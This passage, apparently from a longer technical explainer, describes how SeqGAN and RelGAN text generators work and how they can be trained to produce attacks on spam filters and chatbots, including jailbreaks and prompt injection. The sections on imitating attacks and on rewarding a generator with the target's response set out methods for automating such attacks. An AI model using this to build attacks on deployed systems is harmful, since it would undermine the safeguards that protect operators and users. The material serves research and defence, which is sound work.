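# Generating text attacks on language models with SeqGAN and RelGAN: how the generators work and how well the attacks succeed

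## What a text GAN is, and what counts as a text attack

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator scores how likely each sample is to come from a collection of real examples, and the generator is trained to raise that score. GANs first succeeded with images. Text took longer because words do not vary smoothly as pixels do, and researchers found two main ways around this. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a generator by reinforcement learning, while *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) replaced the choice of each word with a smooth approximation.

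SeqGAN was tested on Chinese poems and political speeches, and RelGAN on image captions and news sentences. Neither was designed for attacks, but a few researchers have since trained these generators, or related ones, to write messages that make a spam filter or a chatbot fail. Whether they produce new attacks that work or only plausible copies of old ones depends on what the training signal measures.

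### Tokens and maximum-likelihood training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

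The ordinary way to train such a model is maximum-likelihood training, or MLE. For a real text with tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum small:

$$J(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Training lowers the sum by raising the probability of each token that actually came next. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) judged in their survey *Neural Text Generation* that MLE converges better and trains more robustly than its rivals, and noted that most applied generators of the time used it.

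Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) has a known weakness called exposure bias. During training the model always continues a real text, but in use it continues its own. One odd token early on creates a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next token more likely to be odd as well, so the problem grows with length. A GAN could in principle remedy this, since the discriminator judges texts that the generator wrote entirely by itself. However, both SeqGAN and RelGAN start with MLE and add adversarial training afterwards, so part of any success they have may come from plain language modelling.

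### The game between generator and discriminator

The scheme dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Write $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ for the sample that the generator makes out of random noise $z$. The two networks then play

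$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives real samples high scores, and the second is large when it gives generated samples low scores. Training updates the discriminator to increase the sum of the two terms and the generator to decrease it.

For a given generator, with sample distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

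$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

A sentence three times as frequent in the real data as in the generator's output gets a score of 0.75. A sentence that the generator writes more often than it appears in the real data scores below 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this discriminator into the objective and found that the result reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$, if and only if $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, so an optimal generator reproduces the distribution of its training data. The discriminator can then do no better than score every sentence 0.5.

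Real training only approximates this. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at each step, but in practice training alternates small updates to the two networks. Early on, the discriminator confidently rejects nearly every generated sample, which leaves the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which keeps the same fixed point but gives much stronger early gradients.

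Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) traces it to the order in which the two networks are optimised. In the intended order, the discriminator is fully optimised against each version of the generator. If the generator is instead optimised against a fixed discriminator, its best strategy is to always produce the one sample that the discriminator scores highest. Updating both networks simultaneously does not clearly favour the intended order over the other. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common.

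### Why drawing a word blocks the gradient

The generator learns from the discriminator through a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how much the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. This works for images because a small change in a parameter makes a pixel slightly brighter, which slightly changes the discriminator's score. It doesn't work directly for text because one word can't change gradually into another.

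For example, a generator might have to finish the sentence "the door is" with *open*, *shut* or *red*, which it scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To draw a word, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1. It writes *open* if the number is below 0.665, *shut* if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and *red* if it is higher. If the number is 0.40, the sentence ends in *open*. Raising the score for *open* from 2 to 2.01 raises its probability to 0.667, but the same random number still gives *open*. The discriminator receives the same sentence and returns the same score, so the change has no measured effect, although it may have been an improvement. The word would change only if the random number were between 0.665 and 0.667, and then it would switch from *shut* to *open* with no intermediate step.

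Nie and colleagues show that a generator that samples discrete tokens gets no gradient from the discriminator. If $y_{t+1}$ is the token drawn at step $t$ and $\theta$ is the generator's parameters, then $\partial y_{t+1} / \partial \theta = 0$ almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by this factor, so the generator's gradient is zero too. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradient is guidance for changing the output slightly, and the dictionary probably has no word that corresponds to a slight change of *open*.

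Reinforcement learning avoids this obstacle by treating the discriminator's score as a reward. The generator writes a text, the discriminator scores it, and the update raises the log-probability of the tokens in proportion to the score. This works because the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 vary smoothly with the parameters, even though the drawn word does not. The score is only a multiplier, so there is no need to differentiate through the draw. SeqGAN uses this method and scores unfinished texts with random completions, called rollouts.

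Continuous relaxation changes what the discriminator receives. In place of the word *open* it gets a blend, for instance 0.90 *open*, 0.08 *shut* and 0.02 *red*, which shifts a little when the scores shift a little. Gradients pass through the blend as they pass through a pixel. RelGAN does this with a technique called the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. The cost is that the discriminator trains on mixtures of words that no reader will ever meet. (The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* lists a further possibility, in which the generator produces continuous word vectors and a decoder turns them into words. Neither SeqGAN nor RelGAN uses it.)

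### Attacks on classifiers and on chat systems

The oldest kind of text attack is the evasion of a classifier. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ an input that it labels correctly as $y$. The attacker adds a small change $\eta$ and obtains an adversarial example:

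$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y$$

In a targeted attack, the classifier must assign a particular wrong label, $f(x') = y'$. A filter with two labels has only one wrong label for each input, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A white-box attacker knows something about the classifier's internals, such as its parameters or training data, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs.

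The definition requires that the correct label of $x'$ still be $y$, which is harder to ensure for text than for images. A change of a few pixel values can be invisible, so the image usually keeps its correct label, but a changed word is visible and may alter the meaning. Someone who rewrites a spam message into a harmless note about a meeting has not evaded the spam filter, because the message is no longer spam and the filter should let it through.

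Attacks on chat systems differ in that there is usually no original message whose meaning the attacker must preserve, and success depends on what the model does next. A prompt injection is text that puts an attacker's instructions into a language model's input, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. The two only partly overlap. For example, a shop's chatbot that reveals a confidential discount code has broken its operator's instructions but may not have broken a safety rule. The term "prompt attack" covers both.

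People also build attack generators for defence. In *Graph of Attacks with Pruning*, Schwartz and Bespalov (2025) used machine-written jailbreaks to fine-tune content-moderation systems and reported that the rate of true detections rose by 108.5 per cent.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and papers on text attacks with GANs use both. In "generative adversarial network", it refers to the game between two networks during training, in which the generator's opponent is a discriminator that is normally not used after training. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* remarks that this arrangement could also be called cooperative, with the discriminator as a teacher that shares what it has estimated. In "adversarial example", the word refers to an input that someone designed to cause an error in a system already in use.

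The two senses of "adversarial" have been confused since GANs were introduced. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) devotes a paragraph to the confusion and points out that adversarial examples are not a mechanism for training a generative model. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), which uses the GAN framework to write adversarial examples, distinguishes the two senses in a footnote. A GAN that writes captions is harmless even though its training is adversarial, and a person with a thesaurus can write adversarial examples without using a GAN.

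### Imitating attacks and learning what works

The same GAN can train on a collection of prompt attacks instead of captions. The discriminator then learns to tell the collected attacks from the generated ones, and the generator gets a high score for text that looks as if it belongs to the collection. No message reaches a chatbot during training, so the training signal contains no information about whether a message would succeed against one.

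A plain text GAN that works perfectly succeeds only as often as the messages it imitates, and the formula for the best discriminator shows why. Suppose that 20 per cent of the collected messages defeat a certain chatbot, that 60 per cent of the generator's messages do, and that the generator's effective and ineffective messages each resemble the collected ones of the same kind. The effective messages then get a score of $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, and the ineffective ones $0.8/(0.8+0.4) \approx 0.67$. Training therefore penalises the generator for producing too many effective messages and pulls its success rate back towards 20 per cent.

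A generator that imitates its training texts imperfectly could succeed more or less often than they do, but only by luck. It may garble a detail the attack depends on while still producing text that resembles the training texts, and the discriminator, which scores only that resemblance, may not lower the score. If the training set contains only messages that succeeded, the target's past responses have shaped the data, and the generator picks up some of that influence through imitation. Even then, it learns nothing from its own failures. The natural baseline for such a generator is the success rate of its training messages against the same target.

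Wong's design shows the alternative. She removed the trainable discriminator and put the target, a fixed spam classifier, in its place. The generator rewrites a spam message $x$ as $x'$, the classifier returns its confidence $Q_-(x')$ in the wrong label, "not spam", and this confidence becomes part of the reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_{\text{adv}}\, Q_-(x') + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cos\big(\text{Judge}(x), \text{Judge}(x')\big)\right]$$

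The second part compares $x$ with $x'$ using a separate network, the judge, which turns each text into a vector. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. Without the second part, the generator could get its full reward for any text that the classifier lets through, whether or not it was spam. Wong needed access only to the classifier's confidence in its answers, not to its parameters. The classifier never changes during training, so the generator is searching for weak points in a fixed system rather than competing with a network that also learns.

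Of the two set-ups, only training on the target's response can teach a generator which attacks work. But expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the single best text, so this training doesn't encourage variety, even after the generator has found one successful rewriting. A loss can also combine the target's response with a discriminator's score. The important question about any generator presented as an attacker is therefore whether its loss included the target's response at all.

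### The measures

Most published measures of text GANs concern only the text. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences a generated text shares with reference texts. Let $p_n$ be the share of the generated text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference, where a repeated sequence counts at most as often as the reference contains it. With $c$ for the length of the generated text and $r$ for that of the reference,

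$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

The first factor lowers the score of texts that are too short. For example, if the generated text is "the door is open now" and the reference is "the door is shut now", four of the five words and two of the four word pairs match, so BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$. Higher scores are better. Text GANs have no single correct output to compare with, so Yu and colleagues used the whole test set as references, and Nie and colleagues followed them. A match with any test sentence therefore counts.

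Self-BLEU applies the same formula to a generator's own outputs $y_1, \dots, y_M$, with all the others as references for each:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i, \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A generator that repeats one sentence for ever scores 1. High values mean low diversity.

The two negative log-likelihoods, NLL-oracle and NLL-gen, use probabilities instead of matching words. For NLL-oracle the experimenters need a source of "real" text whose probabilities they know exactly. Yu and colleagues made one by giving a recurrent network random weights. They called it the oracle, had it write 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data, and then computed how probable the oracle found the trained generator's output. NLL-gen exchanges the roles and computes how probable the generator finds real text:

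$$\text{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[\log P_{\text{oracle}}(y)], \qquad \text{NLL}_{\text{gen}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log P_\theta(x)]$$

Lower is better for both NLL-oracle and NLL-gen. NLL-oracle mainly reflects quality, while NLL-gen reflects coverage. A generator that covers more of the real data gets a lower NLL-gen (Yin et al., 2020, *Meta-CoTGAN*). NLL-gen needs no oracle, so it also works on natural text.

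A small example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose the real data are the words *open* and *shut*, each appearing half the time. A generator that matches this scores 0.69 on both NLL-oracle and NLL-gen. A collapsed generator that writes *open* 99 times in 100 still scores 0.69 on NLL-oracle, because both words are equally likely in the real data, but its NLL-gen worsens to 2.31 because it rarely writes *shut*.

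The SeqGAN paper defines NLL-oracle as a sum over the tokens of a sequence, but its published values make sense only as averages per token. Sequences of 20 random tokens score 10.31. If that were the sum, the oracle would have given a random token a typical probability of about 0.60, which is impossible with a vocabulary of two or more words.

Attack success rate is the only one of the five measures that involves a target. For $N$ attempts,

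$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of attempts that achieve the stated aim}}{N}$$

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the rule for judging it. If rewriting a message raises a spam filter's confidence that it is "not spam" from 1 to 10 per cent, the filter's output has changed a lot, but the message still lands in the spam folder. With a chatbot, a program can check whether a reply contains a password, but a person or another model has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and judges differ. The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per goal. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries will reach the goal about 65 per cent of the time, so the same generator could be reported as having a 10 or 65 per cent success rate.

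## How SeqGAN learns from a reinforcement signal

A discriminator's score can serve as a reward, but it is available only once the text is complete. If a 20-token text scores 0.3, the score alone does not show which tokens lowered it. SeqGAN therefore estimates a separate value for every token, but these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation.

### Writing as a series of decisions

Yu and colleagues describe text generation in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the unfinished text $Y_{1:t-1}$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The generator is the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$. Chance enters only through the choice of token, since the next state is simply the old text with the new token added. There is no reward until the text reaches its full length $T$. The reward is then the discriminator's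 score, $D_\phi(Y_{1:T})$, and training tries to maximise its average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y_{1:T} \sim G_\theta}\left[D_\phi(Y_{1:T})\right]$$

The generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. The discriminator is a convolutional network. For 20-token texts, it has 1,720 filters, each responding to a pattern in a window of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens, and it keeps only each filter's strongest response. It trains on finished texts, so its score for an unfinished text would mean little.

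### Rollouts

To value a token, the program keeps the text up to and including that token, completes it at random $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the results. These random completions are the rollouts:

$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_\phi(Y^n_{1:T}) & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] D_\phi(Y_{1:T}) & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

Here $Y^n_{1:T}$ is the $n$-th completed text. The last token needs no rollouts because the text is already complete. The rollout policy $G_\beta$, a copy of the generator, produces the completions. Yu and colleagues note that a simpler network could produce them faster. They compare the method to chess and Go, where a player may give up an immediate advantage to win later. Similarly, an unusual word can get a high value if it tends to lead to good sentences.

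The computation needed for rollouts grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A token at position $t$ leaves $T - t$ tokens to fill in, so $N$ rollouts at every position require $N \cdot T(T-1)/2$ sampled tokens. With 16 rollouts, a text of 20 tokens, about the length of the Chinese poems in the SeqGAN tests, requires $16 \times 190 = 3{,}040$ sampled tokens. A text of 150 tokens is 7.5 times as long but requires $16 \times 11{,}175 = 178{,}800$, about 59 times as many. These counts are for one generated text in one update. The discriminator also has to score 2,385 completed texts for the longer text, compared with 305 for the shorter one.

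### One update by hand

The values tell the program which tokens to make more likely. Yu and colleagues derive the gradient of the average reward as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y_{1:T} \sim G_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} Q(Y_{1:t-1}, a)\, \nabla_\theta G_\theta(a \mid Y_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Here $a$ runs over every token that could come next. A change in $\theta$ affects the next token and every token after it. Differentiating the value of a state therefore gives two terms, one for the choice of the next token and one for the value of the next state. Expanding the second term the same way at each position until the text ends gives one term per token.

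Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens. The generator gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Four rollouts after A score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so A has a value of 0.5, and the rollouts after B average 0.15. The expected value at this position is

$$V = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.29$$

The probabilities come from a softmax, and in that case the gradient for a token's logit (its score before the softmax) is its probability times the difference between its value and $V$:

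$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_A} = 0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.29) = +0.084, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial z_B} = 0.6 \times (0.15 - 0.29) = -0.084$$

With a step size of 1, the probability of A rises from 0.40 to 0.44 and the expected value from 0.29 to 0.30.

A real vocabulary has thousands of tokens, and running rollouts for all of them at every position would be far too slow. The program values only the token it has drawn and uses

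$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Ronald Williams published this kind of update in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In the example, if the program draws A, the logit of A goes up by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. If it draws B, the logit of A goes down by $0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.06$. The average is $0.4 \times 0.30 - 0.6 \times 0.06 = 0.084$, as before. But six times in ten the update moves in the wrong direction, because B's score is poor but still positive.

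### The training loop

The whole procedure, as Yu and colleagues give it, runs as follows.

1. Train the generator on the real texts with MLE.
2. Copy its parameters into the rollout policy.
3. Generate a set of fake texts and train the discriminator to tell them from the real ones.
4. Update the generator a set number of times (the "g-steps"). Each time, generate text, estimate the value of every token with rollouts, and apply the update.
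5. Train the discriminator a set number of times (the "d-steps"). Each time, generate as many new fakes as there are real texts and make $k$ passes, or epochs, over the mixture.
6. Copy the generator's new parameters into the rollout policy and return to step 4, until the results stop improving.

Adversarial training depends heavily on the MLE training in step 1. When Yu and colleagues stopped MLE after 20 epochs, far short of convergence, adversarial training improved the generator only slowly and erratically. They attribute this to the discriminator easily recognising nearly random text, so that almost every token gets the same low reward and the generator gets little guidance on which tokens are better.

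The reward in step 4 can come from something other than a discriminator. Yu and colleagues also ran the algorithm with BLEU as the reward, and any other score for a finished text would work, including one computed from a chatbot's reply. SeqGAN is therefore limited to imitation by its choice of reward, not by the update.

### Why the signal is noisy

The rollouts are one source of noise. The four scores for A range from 0.2 to 0.9, so their mean of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. Halving that error requires four times as many rollouts. If the second rollout had been the only one, A would have had a value of 0.2 and hardly any advantage over B.

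Sampling the token adds more noise, which can be reduced by subtracting a baseline, usually a running average of past rewards, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.29, drawing A raises its logit by $0.21 \times 0.6 = 0.126$, and drawing B raises the logit of A by $0.14 \times 0.4 = 0.056$, since B scored below average. Both updates are in the right direction and their average is still 0.084, while the standard deviation falls from 0.18 to 0.03. The update in the SeqGAN paper includes no baseline.

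In *ReGAN*, Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues (2018) tried more elaborate remedies. They dropped the rollouts, gave all tokens in a text the same reward, and compared plain REINFORCE with two other estimators, REBAR and RELAX. Both subtract a quantity correlated with the noisy estimate, then add back that quantity's average. This cancels some of the noise without biasing the estimate. REBAR gets the quantity by passing a smoothed version of the generated text through the discriminator. RELAX adds a third network, trained to minimize the variance.

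The test language's only rule was that the letter x alternates with one of four arithmetic signs. On sequences of three symbols, RELAX had the lowest variance and learned fastest. On sequences of fifteen, it did slightly worse than REINFORCE, and the variance, tracked for only one parameter, fluctuated too much for a comparison. Balagopalan and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and their printed samples from both methods contain doubled x's, which break the rule. None of the three estimators learned anything without MLE pretraining. The study gives no reason to expect that lower-variance estimators would make SeqGAN work on messages of 150 tokens.

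*Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the discriminator on the beginnings of texts as well as on whole texts, and using its score for the text so far as the value of the latest token. This needs one discriminator score per token and no rollouts. It also changes what the value means, because a text can begin like a real one and still end up unrealistic. The version used in the experiments kept the rollouts but ended those for early tokens at the average text length. For a text of 20 tokens and an average of 10, that would cut the sampled tokens from 3,040 to 1,440. This version improved SeqGAN's scores on image captions, but the experiments did not test training without rollouts.

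### When the discriminator wins too easily

Even accurate values are of little use if they are all close to zero, because the gradient shrinks with them. Suppose the discriminator in the worked example improves until all its scores are a thousand times smaller. A still scores higher than B by the same ratio, but the gradient drops from 0.084 to 0.000084. Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each parameter's update by its recent typical size. This would restore the gradient's scale but magnify the noise by the same factor.

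Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two discriminators that rank five sentences in the same order. The first gives the worst three sentences scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second gives them $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$. The two are equally good classifiers, but a generator learns much faster and more stably from the first. Lu and colleagues find this odd because a better discriminator should train a generator better.

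Their survey describes two kinds of repair. MaliGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, replaces the score $D$ with $D/(1-D)$ and then rescales the result using a running mean and variance. When $D$ is close to zero the ratio is almost equal to $D$, so the rescaling must do most of the work there. Bootstrapped rescaled activation, from another successor called LeakGAN, discards the scores and keeps only the order. In a batch of $B$ texts, the text in place $i$ gets the reward

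$$R_i = \sigma\left(\delta \cdot \left(0.5 - \frac{i}{B}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ sets how sharply the rewards differ. The text in the middle of the batch always gets 0.5, however small the raw scores are. According to Lu and colleagues, this costs little extra computation and fits easily into other models.

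### How many steps each network gets

A discriminator that is too weak causes a different problem. Yu and colleagues tested four training schedules on the synthetic data from their oracle. The fifth column below, discriminator epochs per generator update, is calculated from the other settings.

| Schedule | Generator updates per cycle | New sets of fakes per cycle | Epochs on each set | Discriminator epochs per generator update | Result |
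|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | Fast at first, then unstable |
| b | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | Less unstable |
| c | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Stable |
| d | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Stable, with better overall performance |

Schedule a updates the generator a hundred times while the discriminator stays the same. The discriminator has learned to recognise fakes from an earlier version of the generator, so its scores become misleading as the fakes change. Schedule c adjusts the discriminator after every generator update, so the generator can't exploit the discriminator's errors for long.

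Yu and colleagues attribute the success of schedule d to the variety of the generated texts, since the discriminator trains on the same real texts with five different sets of generated ones. That is plausible, but schedule d also trains the discriminator for 1.5 times as many epochs as schedule c, and the test does not separate the two causes.

The results favour a well-trained discriminator, while Lu and colleagues warn against one that is too strong. Both can be right, because the schedules in the table began after MLE had already produced a competent generator, and even a well-trained discriminator probably could not reject its texts with near certainty. Each new data set would need its own balance. According to the notes for *SeqGAN PyTorch*, a later reimplementation, a discriminator should be neither too powerful nor so weak that it is only guessing, and the adversarial phase sometimes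 barely improves the negative log-likelihood or even makes it worse.

### What policy gradients change in a pretrained generator

A generator may improve during the adversarial phase without learning from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by training a German-English translation model with MLE and then with REINFORCE. They used rollouts, as SeqGAN does, but the reward was BLEU against a reference translation. The model's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

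They attribute this to REINFORCE making the output distribution more peaked, so that the most likely tokens gain probability at the expense of the rest. Over the BLEU-rewarded run, the average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A more peaked translator picks unlikely words less often, which can improve its score even if it has learned nothing about translation.

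A constant reward can change the token distribution even though the average change in each logit is zero. In the two-token example, with a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, drawing A raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.69, while drawing B lowers it to 0.23. The distribution becomes more lopsided in both cases, and the average entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Real training steps are much smaller, but there are many of them.

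Choshen and colleagues also tested how much REINFORCE can raise the probability of a good token that starts out unlikely. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, they gave the best token a reward of 2, ten initially likely tokens a reward of 1, and all others a reward of 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started out ranked second. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, because REINFORCE reinforces only the tokens it samples and seldom samples unlikely ones. In their actual translation model, when the correct token was not already ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

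Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed part of this in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They separated two situations. When the model had already trained on the same kind of text, the best reinforcement method added only about 0.5 BLEU, and a constant reward added almost nothing. When the model had to adapt to a new kind of text, the reward made a large difference:

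| Training after MLE, on a new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE with a constant reward | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE with BLEU as reward | 22.62 |
| The same, with a baseline | 24.53 |

The constant reward made the distribution more peaked than any other method did but brought no gain, so peakedness alone cannot explain the improvements. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance, moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. Their experiments show that a pretrained model can learn something new from policy gradients if the reward contains information the model lacks and sampling explores enough to find it.

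SeqGAN resembles the less favourable of these situations. Its discriminator's real examples come from the same texts that the generator has already learned from, so the reward adds little beyond correcting the errors that MLE left. Yu and colleagues did not test a constant reward, which would have shown how much of SeqGAN's advantage comes from a more peaked distribution. They found that the discriminator's score worked better than BLEU as a reward on synthetic data, which suggests that the score contributed something. A reward based on a chatbot's responses would carry new information, but the generator would still have to sample an effective wording before the reward could reinforce it. Without more exploratory sampling, it would mostly choose among wordings that MLE had already made likely.

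## How RelGAN uses relational memory and a continuous relaxation

RelGAN needs neither rewards nor rollouts, because the discriminator's gradient flows directly back into the generator. Nie and colleagues gave the generator a relational memory, replaced each sampled token with a continuous approximation, and used a discriminator that scores multiple representations of the same text. The approximation makes the gradient possible, but training depends heavily on how closely it resembles a real token.

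### A memory updated by attention

SeqGAN and most of its successors use an LSTM as the generator, which packs everything about the text so far into one vector. In earlier text GANs, the discriminator's loss dropped almost to its minimum within a few iterations, a sign that the discriminator could easily tell generated text from real text. Nie and colleagues suspected that the LSTM was too weak, so they replaced it with a relational memory. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues, 2018) introduced this design for tasks that require comparing things seen at different times.

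The memory is a matrix $M_t$ whose rows are called slots. When a new token arrives as a vector $x_t$, each slot produces a query, and each slot and $x_t$ also produce a key and a value. A slot then takes in a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on those whose keys best match its query. This operation is called self-attention:

$$\tilde{M}^{(h)}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{M_t W_q^{(h)} \left([M_t; x_t] W_k^{(h)}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) [M_t; x_t]\, W_v^{(h)}$$

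Here $[M_t; x_t]$ is the memory with the new token as an extra row, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the matrices $W$ are learned. Several heads, indexed by $h$, do this in parallel with their own matrices, and their results side by side form $\tilde{M}_{t+1}$. Two further functions, which contain gates much like those of an LSTM, turn this proposal into the next memory and the logits for the next token:

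$$M_{t+1} = f_1(\tilde{M}_{t+1}, M_t), \qquad o_t = f_2(\tilde{M}_{t+1}, M_t)$$

RelGAN's relational memory stays the same size however long the text gets, whereas a transformer, the usual design for current language models, attends to all the earlier tokens.

RelGAN's generator is closer to an LSTM than the word "relational" suggests, because the experiments used only one memory slot, with two heads. With no other slots to interact with, each head only weighs the old memory against the new token. For example, if the scaled match is 1 for the memory and 0 for the token, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Santoro and colleagues point out that an LSTM's gates also choose what to write into memory, though at a different granularity.

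Santoro and colleagues also used a single slot for language modelling, because a large memory with several slots was too slow to run. On Wikipedia text it reached a perplexity of 31.6, against 34.3 for an LSTM. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. But the relational memory did well when it had seen only a few preceding words, while the LSTM gained much more from a long context. This weakens the case for RelGAN's design, which Nie and colleagues chose partly to capture long-range dependencies. They cite RelGAN's larger lead on longer synthetic sequences as evidence that the memory captures them, but the systems they compare differ in more than the memory.

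### Replacing the drawn token with a blend

The relaxation has two steps. The first, the Gumbel-Max trick, moves the randomness out of the draw. The program adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum:

$$y_{t+1} = \text{one-hot}\left(\arg\max_i \left(o_t^{(i)} + g_t^{(i)}\right)\right), \qquad g_t^{(i)} = -\log(-\log U_t^{(i)})$$

Each $U_t^{(i)}$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a one-hot vector has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other. With noise of this form, known as Gumbel noise, each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. The winner still changes in jumps, so the second step replaces the choice of the largest sum with a softmax:

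$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}\big(\beta (o_t + g_t)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A higher value brings the blend closer to a single token. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, write the same formula with a temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$.

In the earlier example of finishing "the door is", one set of noise values leads to these results:

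| | *open* | *shut* | *red* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Drawn token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend at $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Blend at $\beta = 10$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With the noise held fixed, raising the logit of *open* by 0.01 doesn't change the drawn token, but it raises the weight of *open* in the blend by about 0.0025 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 0.0045 at $\beta = 10$. The change in the blend changes the discriminator's score, and the chain rule no longer contains a factor of zero.

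The discriminator multiplies the blend by an embedding matrix, which normally looks up one token's vector but here averages several. Suppose an embedding assigns *open* the number 1.0, *shut* −0.5 and *red* 0.2. The blend at $\beta = 1$ is then 0.35, which corresponds to none of the three words, and the blend at $\beta = 10$ is 0.93. If a higher number at this position would improve the score, the gradient raises the logit of *open* and lowers the other two. A single draw therefore gives a direction for every token, including those not chosen. But each token's gradient is proportional to its weight in the blend, so a token that starts out very unlikely gets almost no signal.

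### Many embeddings and a relative score

RelGAN's discriminator represents each sentence with $S$ embedding matrices instead of one. The same convolutional classifier scores each representation, and the loss is averaged over all of them. Nie and colleagues suggest that each embedding may capture a different aspect of a sentence, but they did not examine what the embeddings learned. In their main experiments, $S$ was 64 and each embedding had one dimension, so the classifier received 64 versions of each sentence, each with one number per token.

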